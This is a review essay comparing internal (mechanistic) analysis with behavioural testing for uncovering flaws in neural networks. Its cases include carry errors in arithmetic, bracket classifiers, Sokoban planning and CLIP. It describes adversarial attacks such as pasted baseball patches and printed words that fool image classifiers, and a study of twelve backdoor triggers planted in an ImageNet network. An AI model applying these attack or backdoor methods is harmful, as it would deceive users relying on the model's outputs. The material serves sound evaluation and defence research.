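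Behavioural tests have since found the same sort of shortcut in large language models, where nobody has a complete account of the mechanism. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) sorted three-digit sums by where a carry starts and how far it travels. The models usually got the first digit right when the next column was enough to determine it, but often got it wrong when the carry came from further away, as in 246 + 155. This is close to the rule Quirke and Barez found by studying attention heads. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) likewise used outputs alone to model the carry errors of recent language models. Several models got about as many difficult carries right before their first mistake as one would expect if each carry had the same independent chance of going wrong.

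### Whether a string of brackets balances

In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a detailed account of a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". This network only had to classify the whole string, whereas Wen and colleagues' networks had to predict the next bracket. It was right on 99.99% of random strings.

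According to the account, the network combines two tests. A string passes the count test if it starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It passes the horizon test if, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test at its last bracket. The network uses one early attention head to compute the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string, rather than keeping a running total. Later parts check whether that proportion exceeds a half. Two other heads output the result of the count test, and a third outputs the result of the horizon test.

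The researchers checked this with causal scrubbing, a method that turns an explanation into a set of permitted swaps. If a head passes on nothing except the result of the horizon test, then its activity on one string should be interchangeable with its activity on any other string that has the same result. The method makes all the swaps that the explanation permits and measures the loss, L, of the altered network. The original loss was close to zero, and matching the network's answers with the wrong strings at random gave a loss of 4.30. The score is therefore approximately

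loss recovered = 1 − L/4.30.

A simple version of the account, which left out the check on the first bracket, recovered 88%. Including the check raised this to 93%. When the researchers added more detail about how the heads get their information, the score for the combined account fell to 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22.

One member of the team later pointed out an awkward comparison. In the random strings, 26% were balanced. A program that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

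−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.573.

The constant guess has less than half the loss of the scrubbed network, and would score about 87% on the team's own scale. The scale is generous because the original network is very confident, and confident answers matched with the wrong strings incur a huge loss. The researcher defended the 72% result by saying that the scrubbed network was overconfident too, and that its outputs would probably predict far better than a constant guess if someone rescaled them. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about a result worse than a constant guess without extensive justification. The critic has a point about the detailed account, since the rescaling was only suggested. The simple account with the check on the first bracket clearly beat the constant guess, so there is better evidence for the outline than for the details.

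Causal scrubbing can also give too high a score. When the researchers split one part of their explanation into more specific claims, the score rose from 77% to 84%, for reasons they thought unjustified. Other researchers later tested the method on artificial computations whose workings they knew. False explanations sometimes passed because the swaps improved some answers and worsened others, leaving the average unchanged. This is a serious weakness when looking for a wrong algorithm, since the inputs where the explanation doesn't match the network may be the ones that matter.

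The account revealed an imperfection. The early head that computes proportions also gives some weight to brackets before the position in question. On a string such as "))))))(", which ends in an opening bracket after many closing ones, the head responsible for the horizon test may therefore not clearly detect the error. But the count test does, because the string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers proved that, in their idealised version of the algorithm, at least one of the two tests always detects an error like this. If the numbers are equal and the later part of the string has too many opening brackets, the earlier part must have too few. Mixing in a little of the earlier part reduces the measured excess but can't eliminate it.

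The real network did struggle on deliberately difficult strings that its makers had included in the training data. The researchers left those strings out of their analysis to keep the task manageable, and suggested that a more exact account of the network's imperfect rules might help predict these failures. So internal analysis of this classifier found an oddity that the rest of the algorithm corrects, while the failures came from strings that people had written to be hard.

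### Two accounts of the same networks

The addition and bracket accounts each came mainly from one team. The networks that combine two rearrangements of a few objects have rival accounts, one based on matrices and the other on families of rearrangements. In the matrix account, which Chughtai and colleagues set out in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the matrix ρ(a) for each rearrangement a is such that

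ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab),

where ab is the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both. The network picks the answer whose matrix fits the product best.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found the families through a histogram of one neuron's inputs. The inputs took only a few distinct values, as did those of nearly every other neuron. In their account, a typical neuron detects whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from a particular starting place to a particular final place. One rearrangement moves the object from the starting place to an in-between place, and the other moves whatever is in some in-between place to the final place. Each in-between place has its own number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The neuron receives that number for one rearrangement and the number with its sign reversed for the other. The two inputs cancel only if the in-between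 place is the same for both, which is when the combined rearrangement makes the move in question. With five objects there are 25 such moves, and which of them happen determines the answer.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the accounts. With four objects, for example, each rearrangement corresponds to a turn or reflection of a tetrahedron that makes its corners change places. A matrix can describe the whole movement, and one can also track where a single corner ends up. In this example, Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices and Stander and colleagues had noticed the corners. Wu and colleagues found that the networks combine the two by using matrices that shuffle a fixed set of points. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how networks acquire, during training, the basic matrices from which all the others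 can be built, for any finite collection of operations that combine in this way.

The networks that Stander and colleagues analysed had perfect test accuracy, so there was no flaw for a tester to miss. The dispute is still relevant to how far to trust a single team's account of a larger network. Stander and colleagues described their networks as completely reverse engineered, but Wu and colleagues found that the analysis had overlooked part of the structure. Stander and colleagues concluded that confidence is extremely hard to achieve even in such a simple setting. If one of these networks had contained an unusual rule for a handful of inputs, an account that explained most of the neurons could have left it out.

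### From a known mechanism to a failing input

Internal analysis has more to find in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, because the task involves planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls and can't pull them back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. For each direction of movement, the network keeps several board-shaped grids of numbers. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square is due to move right. The network extends these planned paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

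The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. In 2024, testers found that it could solve a simple zig-zag puzzle up to size 15 but failed on every larger one. The internal analysis showed that the numbers representing a plan fade as the path grows, and on a long path they disappear before the two ends meet. Multiplying two sets of weights by 1.2 made the plans last longer, and the network then solved zig-zags up to size 25. On still larger boards the plans faded again, and a bigger multiplier could leave the network stuck on a bad plan. The testers found the flaw first, but they could not have worked out this partial repair from a list of failed puzzles.

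Taufeeque and colleagues also derived a new prediction from the mechanism. Training penalised every move, so the intended algorithm is to take the shortest path. The mechanism doesn't measure path length. It favours whichever path joins up first, which is usually the shorter one because paths grow one square at a time. To test which rule the network follows, the researchers took a board with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's internal state so that each path was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter.

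This comes closer than the addition study to what a mechanistic auditor hopes for. The internal analysis suggested the difference and the intervention confirmed it, while a tester watching ordinary games would probably have concluded that the network prefers short paths. But the researchers produced the wrong choice by writing half-finished plans into the network's memory. They did not give an ordinary starting position that leads to it, and they describe the mismatch with the training reward as benign. They had also noticed that in ordinary play, moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes made the network switch plans for no good reason, which their account does not explain. They found no clear meaning for 21 of the network's 96 grids.

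The strongest case for mechanistic analysis comes from a hand-built network. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle for which the trading firm set the network's weights itself instead of training them. The network computes the MD5 hash of a piece of text, a 16-byte code from which the text is very hard to recover, and outputs 1 if the hash matches a stored one and 0 otherwise. Almost every input therefore gives 0.

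A university student tried for days to solve the puzzle with automatic solvers. He noticed that the network repeats the same pattern 32 times and guessed that it computes a hash. He compared its second-to-last layer with the output of several hash programs on the same text. MD5 matched, but only for texts of up to 32 characters. After two more days of tracing, he found the reason. The network has to store the text's length in bits as a series of bytes, each at most 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the first two bytes should be 128 and 1, meaning 128 + 1 × 256. The network put 384 in the first byte and 0 in the second. The puzzle's makers had not intended the bug.

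An informed tester who could see only this network's outputs would have had almost no chance of finding the bug. The network answers 0 to a long text whether or not it computes the hash correctly, and finding a text that exposes the bug in the final answer would be about as hard as solving a well-designed hash puzzle. Examining the internals revealed the bug, and tracing the numbers confirmed it, although nobody has shown an input for which the final answer is wrong.

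The discovery was still a kind of test. The student varied the length of the input and compared the network with a program known to be correct, but he compared them at an inner layer because the output revealed so little. This works if a correct program exists and the investigator can recognise its intermediate results inside the network. Both were true of MD5. Nobody has a correct program to compare with for most of the tasks people train networks to do, such as recognising a cow.

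## Models trained on purpose with and without a shortcut

Even without a correct program to compare a network with, researchers can control what it is trained on. They can train one model in conditions that force a shortcut and another in conditions that allow the intended algorithm, then check which tests distinguish the two. Because the researchers know about the shortcut from the start, these experiments can't meet the condition that they first found the flaw through internal analysis. But they can directly compare an internal test with a behavioural test on the same models.

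### Looking a name up or remembering it

Habibi and colleagues ran this experiment on database queries. They used artificial examples from *TinySQL*, a collection that Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) built for interpretability research. In one example, the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" comes with a description of a table called "backup" that has a column called "website", and the right query is SELECT website FROM backup.

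Both models started as copies of the same 33-million-parameter network, which had been trained only on short stories. Habibi and colleagues trained one copy, the lookup model, with the database descriptions in the prompt, so that it could learn to look names up. They trained the other, the memorising model, on the same requests and queries without the descriptions, so it could only memorise which names tend to go with which words.

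The internal test used 100 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had the correct column name in its description, and the other had a different word in its place. Let d be the amount by which the model's score for the correct name exceeds its score for the replacement. The effect of the edit is then

Δ = d(original prompt) − d(edited prompt).

A pair passes if it satisfies three rules:

1. Δ is greater than 0.4, so the edit has a real effect on the model's preference.
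2. Patching the activity at the edited word's position, in a single layer, restores at least 90% of Δ.
3. The layer that most often achieves this across all the pairs also achieves it for this pair.

The lookup model passed on 76 of the 100 pairs and the memorising model on 59. The lookup model also scored 10 to 20 points higher at other thresholds.

A model that had never seen a database description still passed 59% of a test for reading one, perhaps partly because the rules are easy to satisfy. The words in a prompt affect almost any language model somewhat, so an edit could shift the scores by 0.4 even in a model that has never learned to look names up. The patching rule may also add less to the test than it seems to. The two prompts differ by one word, so at the start of the network they differ only at that word's position. Patching there is almost the same as typing the original word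 back in, which would restore the preference in any model. In the lookup model, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.

The test separated the models best when the replacement was a synonym. With pairs such as "price" and "cost", both column names in the training data, the lookup model passed 55% of the time and the memorising model 25%. With synonyms that had never been column names, such as "mouse" and "rat", the rates were 80% and 45%. With unrelated words, such as "price" and "brand", the gap was 5 to 10 points.

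### What the accuracy figures already showed

Habibi and colleagues contrast the 17-point gap in their internal test with a gap of about 5 points in standard accuracy. The 5-point gap is in the share of names each model got right in the format it was trained on. But their accuracy table also gives exact matches, where the whole query has to be right, and results for each model in both formats.

| Model | Description in the test prompt? | Exact matches | Correct names |
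|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Lookup | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Memorising | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Memorising | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |

With the description present, the models' exact-match scores differ by nearly 84 points, about five times the gap in the internal test. Without the description, the memorising model scores 72 points higher. When each model is tested only in its own format, the scores still differ by 22 points. These comparisons require only the models' outputs.

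The memorising model had never seen a description, so the unfamiliar format may have caused some of its errors. The table shows that it still got 83.6% of the names right with the description present. If each query names one column and one database table, at most 2 × 16.4% = 32.8% of its queries had a wrong name, and at least 67% had both names right, yet only 10.4% matched exactly. Most of the failures must therefore have come from something other than a wrong name, such as extra text in the query. The 84-point gap is good evidence that the models differ, but much of it may have little to do with looking names up.

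A more targeted edit would settle this by keeping the description in the prompt and changing only the column name, say from "website" to "homepage". A model that looks the name up will write "homepage", while a model that has memorised the pairing will still write "website". Both prompts have the same format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain why a model follows or ignores the change.

The first rule of the internal test needs only output scores and is very close to this edit. The average Δ was 1.88 for the lookup model and 0.65 for the memorising model, although the paper gives the difference as 1.23 in the text and 0.93 in a table. Habibi and colleagues don't report which names the models wrote after the edit, or how many pairs passed the first rule alone, so their results don't show whether the two patching rules separated the models any better than the edit did.

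### A bracket rule with two readings

In the database study, the training data determined which algorithm each model could learn. In a study of bracket-matching, two algorithms fitted the data equally well, and each network could learn either. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

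The networks had to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting each type of bracket. The data never included a string like "())(", which has equal numbers of each but is badly nested.

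Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the penalty on large weights, the random starting point and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings. They then gave each network 1,000 badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that only counts brackets should accept all of these strings, while one that checks nesting should reject them all. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, only three rejected every string, and 28 rejected at least 90%.

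Another 18 networks, all with a single layer, accepted a badly nested string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would have given too many wrong answers on ordinary strings, so the networks can't have relied on it there, and no test on ordinary strings could have revealed it.

The researchers predicted each network's rule from its internals by looking only at its attention on ordinary strings. A string is badly nested if, at some point, there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. The researchers looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, separated the positions where this was true from the rest. A head counted if it did so on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

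Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Lacking the head was a less reliable sign of failure, because 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings didn't have one. This fits Wen and colleagues' proof that a transformer can match brackets with uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule for networks they had held back. They measured the chance that a predictor would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing. A predictor using the attention heads scored 0.85, but one using only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. The attention heads gave better predictions only for combinations of settings that weren't used to fit the predictors, where they scored 0.73 and the settings scored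 0.54. The internals therefore held some information that the settings didn't, but not enough to be confident about a single network.

The heads that predicted the nesting rule didn't always help to carry it out. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting-related head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Networks with another type got better, which means those heads' attention had been interfering with the rule it predicted. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. An investigator who insisted on confirming the lead by ablation might have rejected a correct prediction, which is another reason to prefer confirming it by testing for a new behaviour.

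A second task, in English, gave a similar result. Li and colleagues studied 79 networks trained to turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the right answer. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", that shortcut wrongly moves "doesn't" instead of "does". Attention to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which networks would avoid the shortcut, with a score of 0.76, but ablating the heads responsible made almost no difference.

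The researchers could have learned more about the bracket networks from a few test inputs than they did from the attention. Two strings, ")(" and "())(", distinguish all three rules. Counting accepts both, checking the nesting rejects both, and going by the first bracket accepts only "())(". Most real networks follow their rule imperfectly, so a tester would want a few dozen strings, which these tiny networks could process almost instantly. Li and colleagues used this kind of test to check their predictions. Their definition of a relevant head also came from the nesting rule, so anyone who knew what to look for inside the networks could have written the strings.

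Internal measurements have since helped to change which rule a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task and estimated how much each training string affected the weights' freedom to vary without raising the loss, both in networks that counted and in networks that checked nesting. Training tends to favour the solution with more of this freedom, so they added strings that they expected to restrict one solution more than the other.

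Adding training strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end made all 100 retrained networks count brackets. A different addition raised the average share of badly nested strings that networks rejected from 31.0% to 49.7%, though not in the way Wang and Murfet had planned. Neither addition included any string on which the two rules disagree, but a developer who knew about the ambiguity could more easily add such strings, like "())(", and label them invalid.

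### Sorted lists that appear too early

Insertion sort takes each item in turn and puts it in its place among the items already sorted. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) points out that all sorting algorithms give the same output for the same input, so a correctly sorted list doesn't show that a network has used insertion sort. Networks trained on this benchmark therefore also learn to predict "hints", which record the intermediate states of the algorithm they are supposed to follow.

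Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's standard network on lists of 16 numbers. The network's decoder normally turns its final internal state into an ordering of the list, but the researchers applied it after every step. Out of 64 lists, 13 came out fully sorted at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Real insertion sort places about one number per step and finished none of the lists before step 14.

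This is strong evidence that the network was not following insertion sort, which would have left the later numbers untouched at step 4. It doesn't show what the network was doing instead, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge, partly because the decoder is not normally used on early states. The decoder may also have been doing some of the sorting, since the numbers determine the sorted order.

The hints are simpler evidence because they are among the network's outputs, so a tester can compare them with the real steps of insertion sort without interpreting any internal activity. The network predicted a representative hint with low accuracy at every step, and its error on the hints as a whole barely fell during training.

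Mylonas and Spyropoulos diagnosed the network only on lists of 16, but longer lists would very probably have exposed a problem. The benchmark's standard test has used lists of 64 numbers since 2022. In the benchmark's original results, a network in which every item exchanged information with every other scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size, but averaged 11.8% on the sorting tasks at the larger size. Such a failure would not by itself rule out insertion sort, since a network could follow the right steps and still lose accuracy as the list grew. The early decoding is better evidence about the network's method, though anyone deciding whether to rely on the network would learn more from the longer lists.

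The diagnosis also led Mylonas and Spyropoulos to build a network that has to return to one of a few fixed states after every step, adapting an earlier design for other algorithms. They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. However, they gave it the result of each comparison between neighbouring numbers, and they had to train it explicitly to recognise when a number had reached its place. Without this explicit training, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

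### Equal scores and different generalisation

Behavioural tests showed in 2019 that repeated training runs can get similar scores and still generalise differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only random factors differed between the runs. On ordinary test data, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

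Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of this difference in the weights of the same 100 models. They blended the weights of each pair of models in various proportions and measured each blend's loss on ordinary data. The loss rose sharply between the two models for some pairs but not for others. This divided the models into two groups with almost the same accuracy on ordinary data, 84.4% and 83.9%. On pairs of sentences that shared their words but not their meaning, the larger group was right 30.1% of the time and the smaller group, which had 12 models, 9.6%.

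Ordinary data was therefore enough to separate the groups, but the specially written sentences were needed to show that the smaller group relied more on shared words. McCoy and colleagues had already used such sentences to find the variation. Blending and evaluating all the pairs took 114 hours of GPU time (time on the chips used to train networks), much more than running 100 models on one more test set would take. The method also found no clear groups among runs of RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer.

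Later work has come closer to explaining why networks with equal scores can use different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, and all of them learned to do this perfectly. With the second attention layer removed, some networks still sorted perfectly and the rest failed completely. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists. The random starting weights largely determined which kind of network emerged. In one set-up, 26% of the networks used both layers, but making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%.

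The networks that used one layer also failed on some lists of 16, those containing only consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in scrambled order. If the numbers range from 1 to 256, as in some of the experiments, a random list of 16 has only about a 2 in 10²³ chance of being consecutive, so random tests at the training length would never have found this failure. But a tester who tried longer lists would have seen failures quickly, because longer lists pack the numbers closer together. Other researchers had reported in 2020 that transformers trained to sort have trouble telling close numbers apart.

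When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that used one layer generalised better. So knowing how many layers a network uses is not enough to predict whether it will fail on longer lists. To learn why the pattern reversed, Gatmiry and colleagues compared the inputs on which each kind of network failed.

It isn't yet clear how well such predictions can work for large models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a contest to find out. Entrants receive a difficult maths problem that a model has solved, along with a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They predict whether the model will still be right on the altered versions. In early trials with a model of 8 billion parameters, a classifier using the model's internal activity was right about 58% of the time and one using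 signals of the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The organisers check the predictions by running the models on altered problems. Anyone with those problems can run the same test, so predicting from internals would be most valuable where nobody can write altered problems with known answers.

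## Flaws in image classifiers found through their internal features

In the training experiments, researchers knew about the shortcut before they looked inside the networks. In two older cases, from 2019 and 2021, researchers first noticed something odd among an image model's internal features, then correctly predicted which pictures would fool it. It is less clear that a tester would have missed these flaws.

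### Baseballs and sharks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network that won a major image-classification contest in 2014. It had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "grey whale" and "frying pan". The researchers wanted an overview of the features in each layer, which they called an activation atlas.

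To make an atlas, the researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each. A program placed these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and generated an image that would produce roughly that average activity. These images, or icons, show recognisable things such as fur, lakes and fruit. An atlas generally took between several minutes and several hours to make.

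The researchers also estimated how much the activity h behind each icon supports each category. If s is the network's score for the category, the estimate is

h · ∂s/∂h,

which multiplies each neuron's activity by the rate at which the score rises with it, and adds up the results.

To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", the researchers arranged the icons by how much more each supported one label than the other. One icon on the shark side also supported "baseball". The network seemed to use the same feature for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should raise the score for "shark". The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer was "baseball". They also found a feature shared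 by steam locomotives and divers' air tanks, which favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", and one for noodles, which favoured "wok" over "frying pan".

They then tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the answer to the predicted category about 40% of the time, or 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether it worked only by covering up the whale. They picked their examples by hand and say that not every pair of categories reveals such a patch.

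Internal analysis clearly came first here, and new behavioural evidence then confirmed the finding. But Carter and colleagues thought another approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically. Adversarial patches, which a program designs by adjusting pixels, already fooled networks far more reliably, although people often struggle to tell what they depict.

A much cruder test would also have included the baseball, because baseballs, steam locomotives and carbonara are all ImageNet categories. A tester could paste one picture from each of the 1,000 categories onto 50 photographs of whales, making 50,000 test images, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. If the baseball worked at the average rate, it would change the classification of about 20 of its 50 photographs to "great white shark", which would be hard to overlook.

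*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does something similar without human help. It first designs artificial patches that fool a network. It then searches about 265,000 ordinary images for those that produce the most similar internal activity, tries 300 of them and keeps the ten that work best. The search found working pictures for all nine pasted-picture attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlas. Most of the pictures resembled the ones people had found by hand, even though the search ran on a different network. The search counts as white-box because it ranks candidates by internal activity, although nobody has to interpret that activity.

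This search came four years after the atlas, and a tester in 2019 might not have thought of pasting baseballs onto whales. But Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, and a tester who knew those photographs could well have guessed the noodle shortcut. That shortcut is also the only one of the three flaws that would often matter in ordinary use, since people cook noodles in frying pans.

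### Written labels and CLIP

OpenAI trained the model CLIP to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI called the finance neuron when announcing the work, responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

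This suggested that writing on a picture could override the object in it. Goh and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier built from CLIP's features. They printed a word or symbol eight times over each of 1,000 photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often the classifier gave the answer they intended. Without the writing, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images.

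| Text added | Wrong answer aimed for | Source of the idea | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Neuron | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | List of category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Neuron | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | piggy bank | Neuron | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too, so anyone with a pen could carry out the attack.

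The researchers found some of the attacks without studying neurons. They found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by trying short category names until some worked, which requires only the model's outputs. Studying the neurons led them to texts that are not category names, such as "meow" and the dollar signs, but these were less effective than "shark".

It is also uncertain whether the neurons provided the first clue. The article presents the attacks as a consequence of the neurons' response to text. But according to its contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images. It is unclear from the notes whether these observations came from neurons or from outputs.

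An informed tester would have had a fair chance of finding this flaw. Testers already used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the cat with elephant skin that Geirhos and colleagues describe, and a wrong label on an object is another conflicting cue. But OpenAI believed that earlier systems did not have this weakness, so a tester used to those systems had less reason to try wrong labels. Someone who knew that CLIP could recognise words would probably have tried them within a day.

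Some neurons also pointed to possible flaws, but nobody measured how often these caused errors. One neuron responded to words about terrorism and to words about Islam, and another linked immigration with Latin America. OpenAI suggests that finding such associations early could help developers prevent harm. This is plausible, but a neuron's response to two things does not show how often the model confuses them in its answers. CLIP may also have an ability without a corresponding neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

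### Cues that nobody suspects

The baseball and the written labels are successes that researchers chose to publish. Controlled studies instead measure how well a tool reveals a known flaw in a network. Many of them test pixel maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. A good pixel map for the grass detector would highlight the meadow but would not show what the network computes from it. Activation atlases and studies of neurons are meant to describe the features the network computes between the image and the answer, so poor results for pixel maps are only indirect evidence about these methods.

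Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both kinds of tool. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every image in one category. They then added the cue to images a network had placed in other categories. They called the network flawed if this changed its answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue.

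Anyone who suspects that the network relies on the tag can check by pasting it onto a few images, which is a counterfactual edit. An explanation tool is therefore most useful when nobody suspects the tag.

The researchers compared each pixel map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For flawed bone-age networks and images with the tag, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps highlighted the tag. But they also highlighted it when the network did not rely on it. On the dog-breed task, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the normal one. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

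A map can't highlight the tag if none of the user's images contains it, so the user could detect the flaw from the maps only if the network's maps of ordinary images looked strange. For three of the four methods, maps from the flawed and normal bone-age networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But somebody checking a real network has no normal version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps doesn't reveal that the cause is a missing tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal an unknown cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal one.

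One of the tools in the study, TCAV, does use internal activity. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV estimates how strongly the network's internal response to that concept affects a category's score. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the pixel maps. It didn't detect the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV can't find a cue the user hasn't thought of, because the user has to supply examples of the concept.

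Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible misleading cues. Without the warning, people gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4 if they saw only the predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifiers. The median was 2 only among people who had both the warning and TCAV.

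The people who saw only predictions could not choose their own test images, so this was not a comparison with targeted testing. An out-of-distribution test might have revealed the model's reliance on the tag even if nobody suspected it, because X-rays from another hospital would not have carried the same tag. Testing on X-rays from other hospitals has exposed shortcuts in real medical models.

### Twelve planted triggers

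Casper and colleagues built a harder test by planting twelve triggers in one ImageNet network. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans applied to an image. The last four were ordinary objects in a photograph, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

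The researchers first tested 16 pixel-map methods on images that contained the patches, measuring how closely each map matched the patch's true position. They compared the methods with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture and uses no information about the network. Most of the methods had difficulty beating it, and only occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, so the best of the 16 methods was itself a systematic behavioural test.

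In the next test, nine tools had no images containing the trigger and had to generate pictures of whatever would produce the wrong answer. A thousand people, divided into groups that saw pictures from one tool or from all nine, tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for style triggers.

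Two of the nine tools made pictures from inner neurons. The researchers doubled the activity of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, and chose the ten that most increased the score for the wrong answer. Pictures made from these neurons helped people less than pictures made from the single output neuron for that answer. Casper and colleagues think this is because a trigger usually affects many neurons at once and individual neurons also respond to irrelevant things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this, but the study did not include them. The best tools were two that design adversarial patches and one that automatically searches ordinary images.

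The task was easier than a real investigation because every tool started with the wrong answer it had to explain, such as "cicada", and people only had to recognise the trigger in a list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so natural flaws may be harder to find.

The study didn't include a group of behavioural testers. Such a group might have found the four objects by running the network on ordinary photographs, since it would have labelled about three in ten pictures with a fork as "cicada". The smiley face would have been much harder to find, because a tester would have had to think of pasting one onto a picture or run an adversarial search.

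### Telling an altered model from its twin

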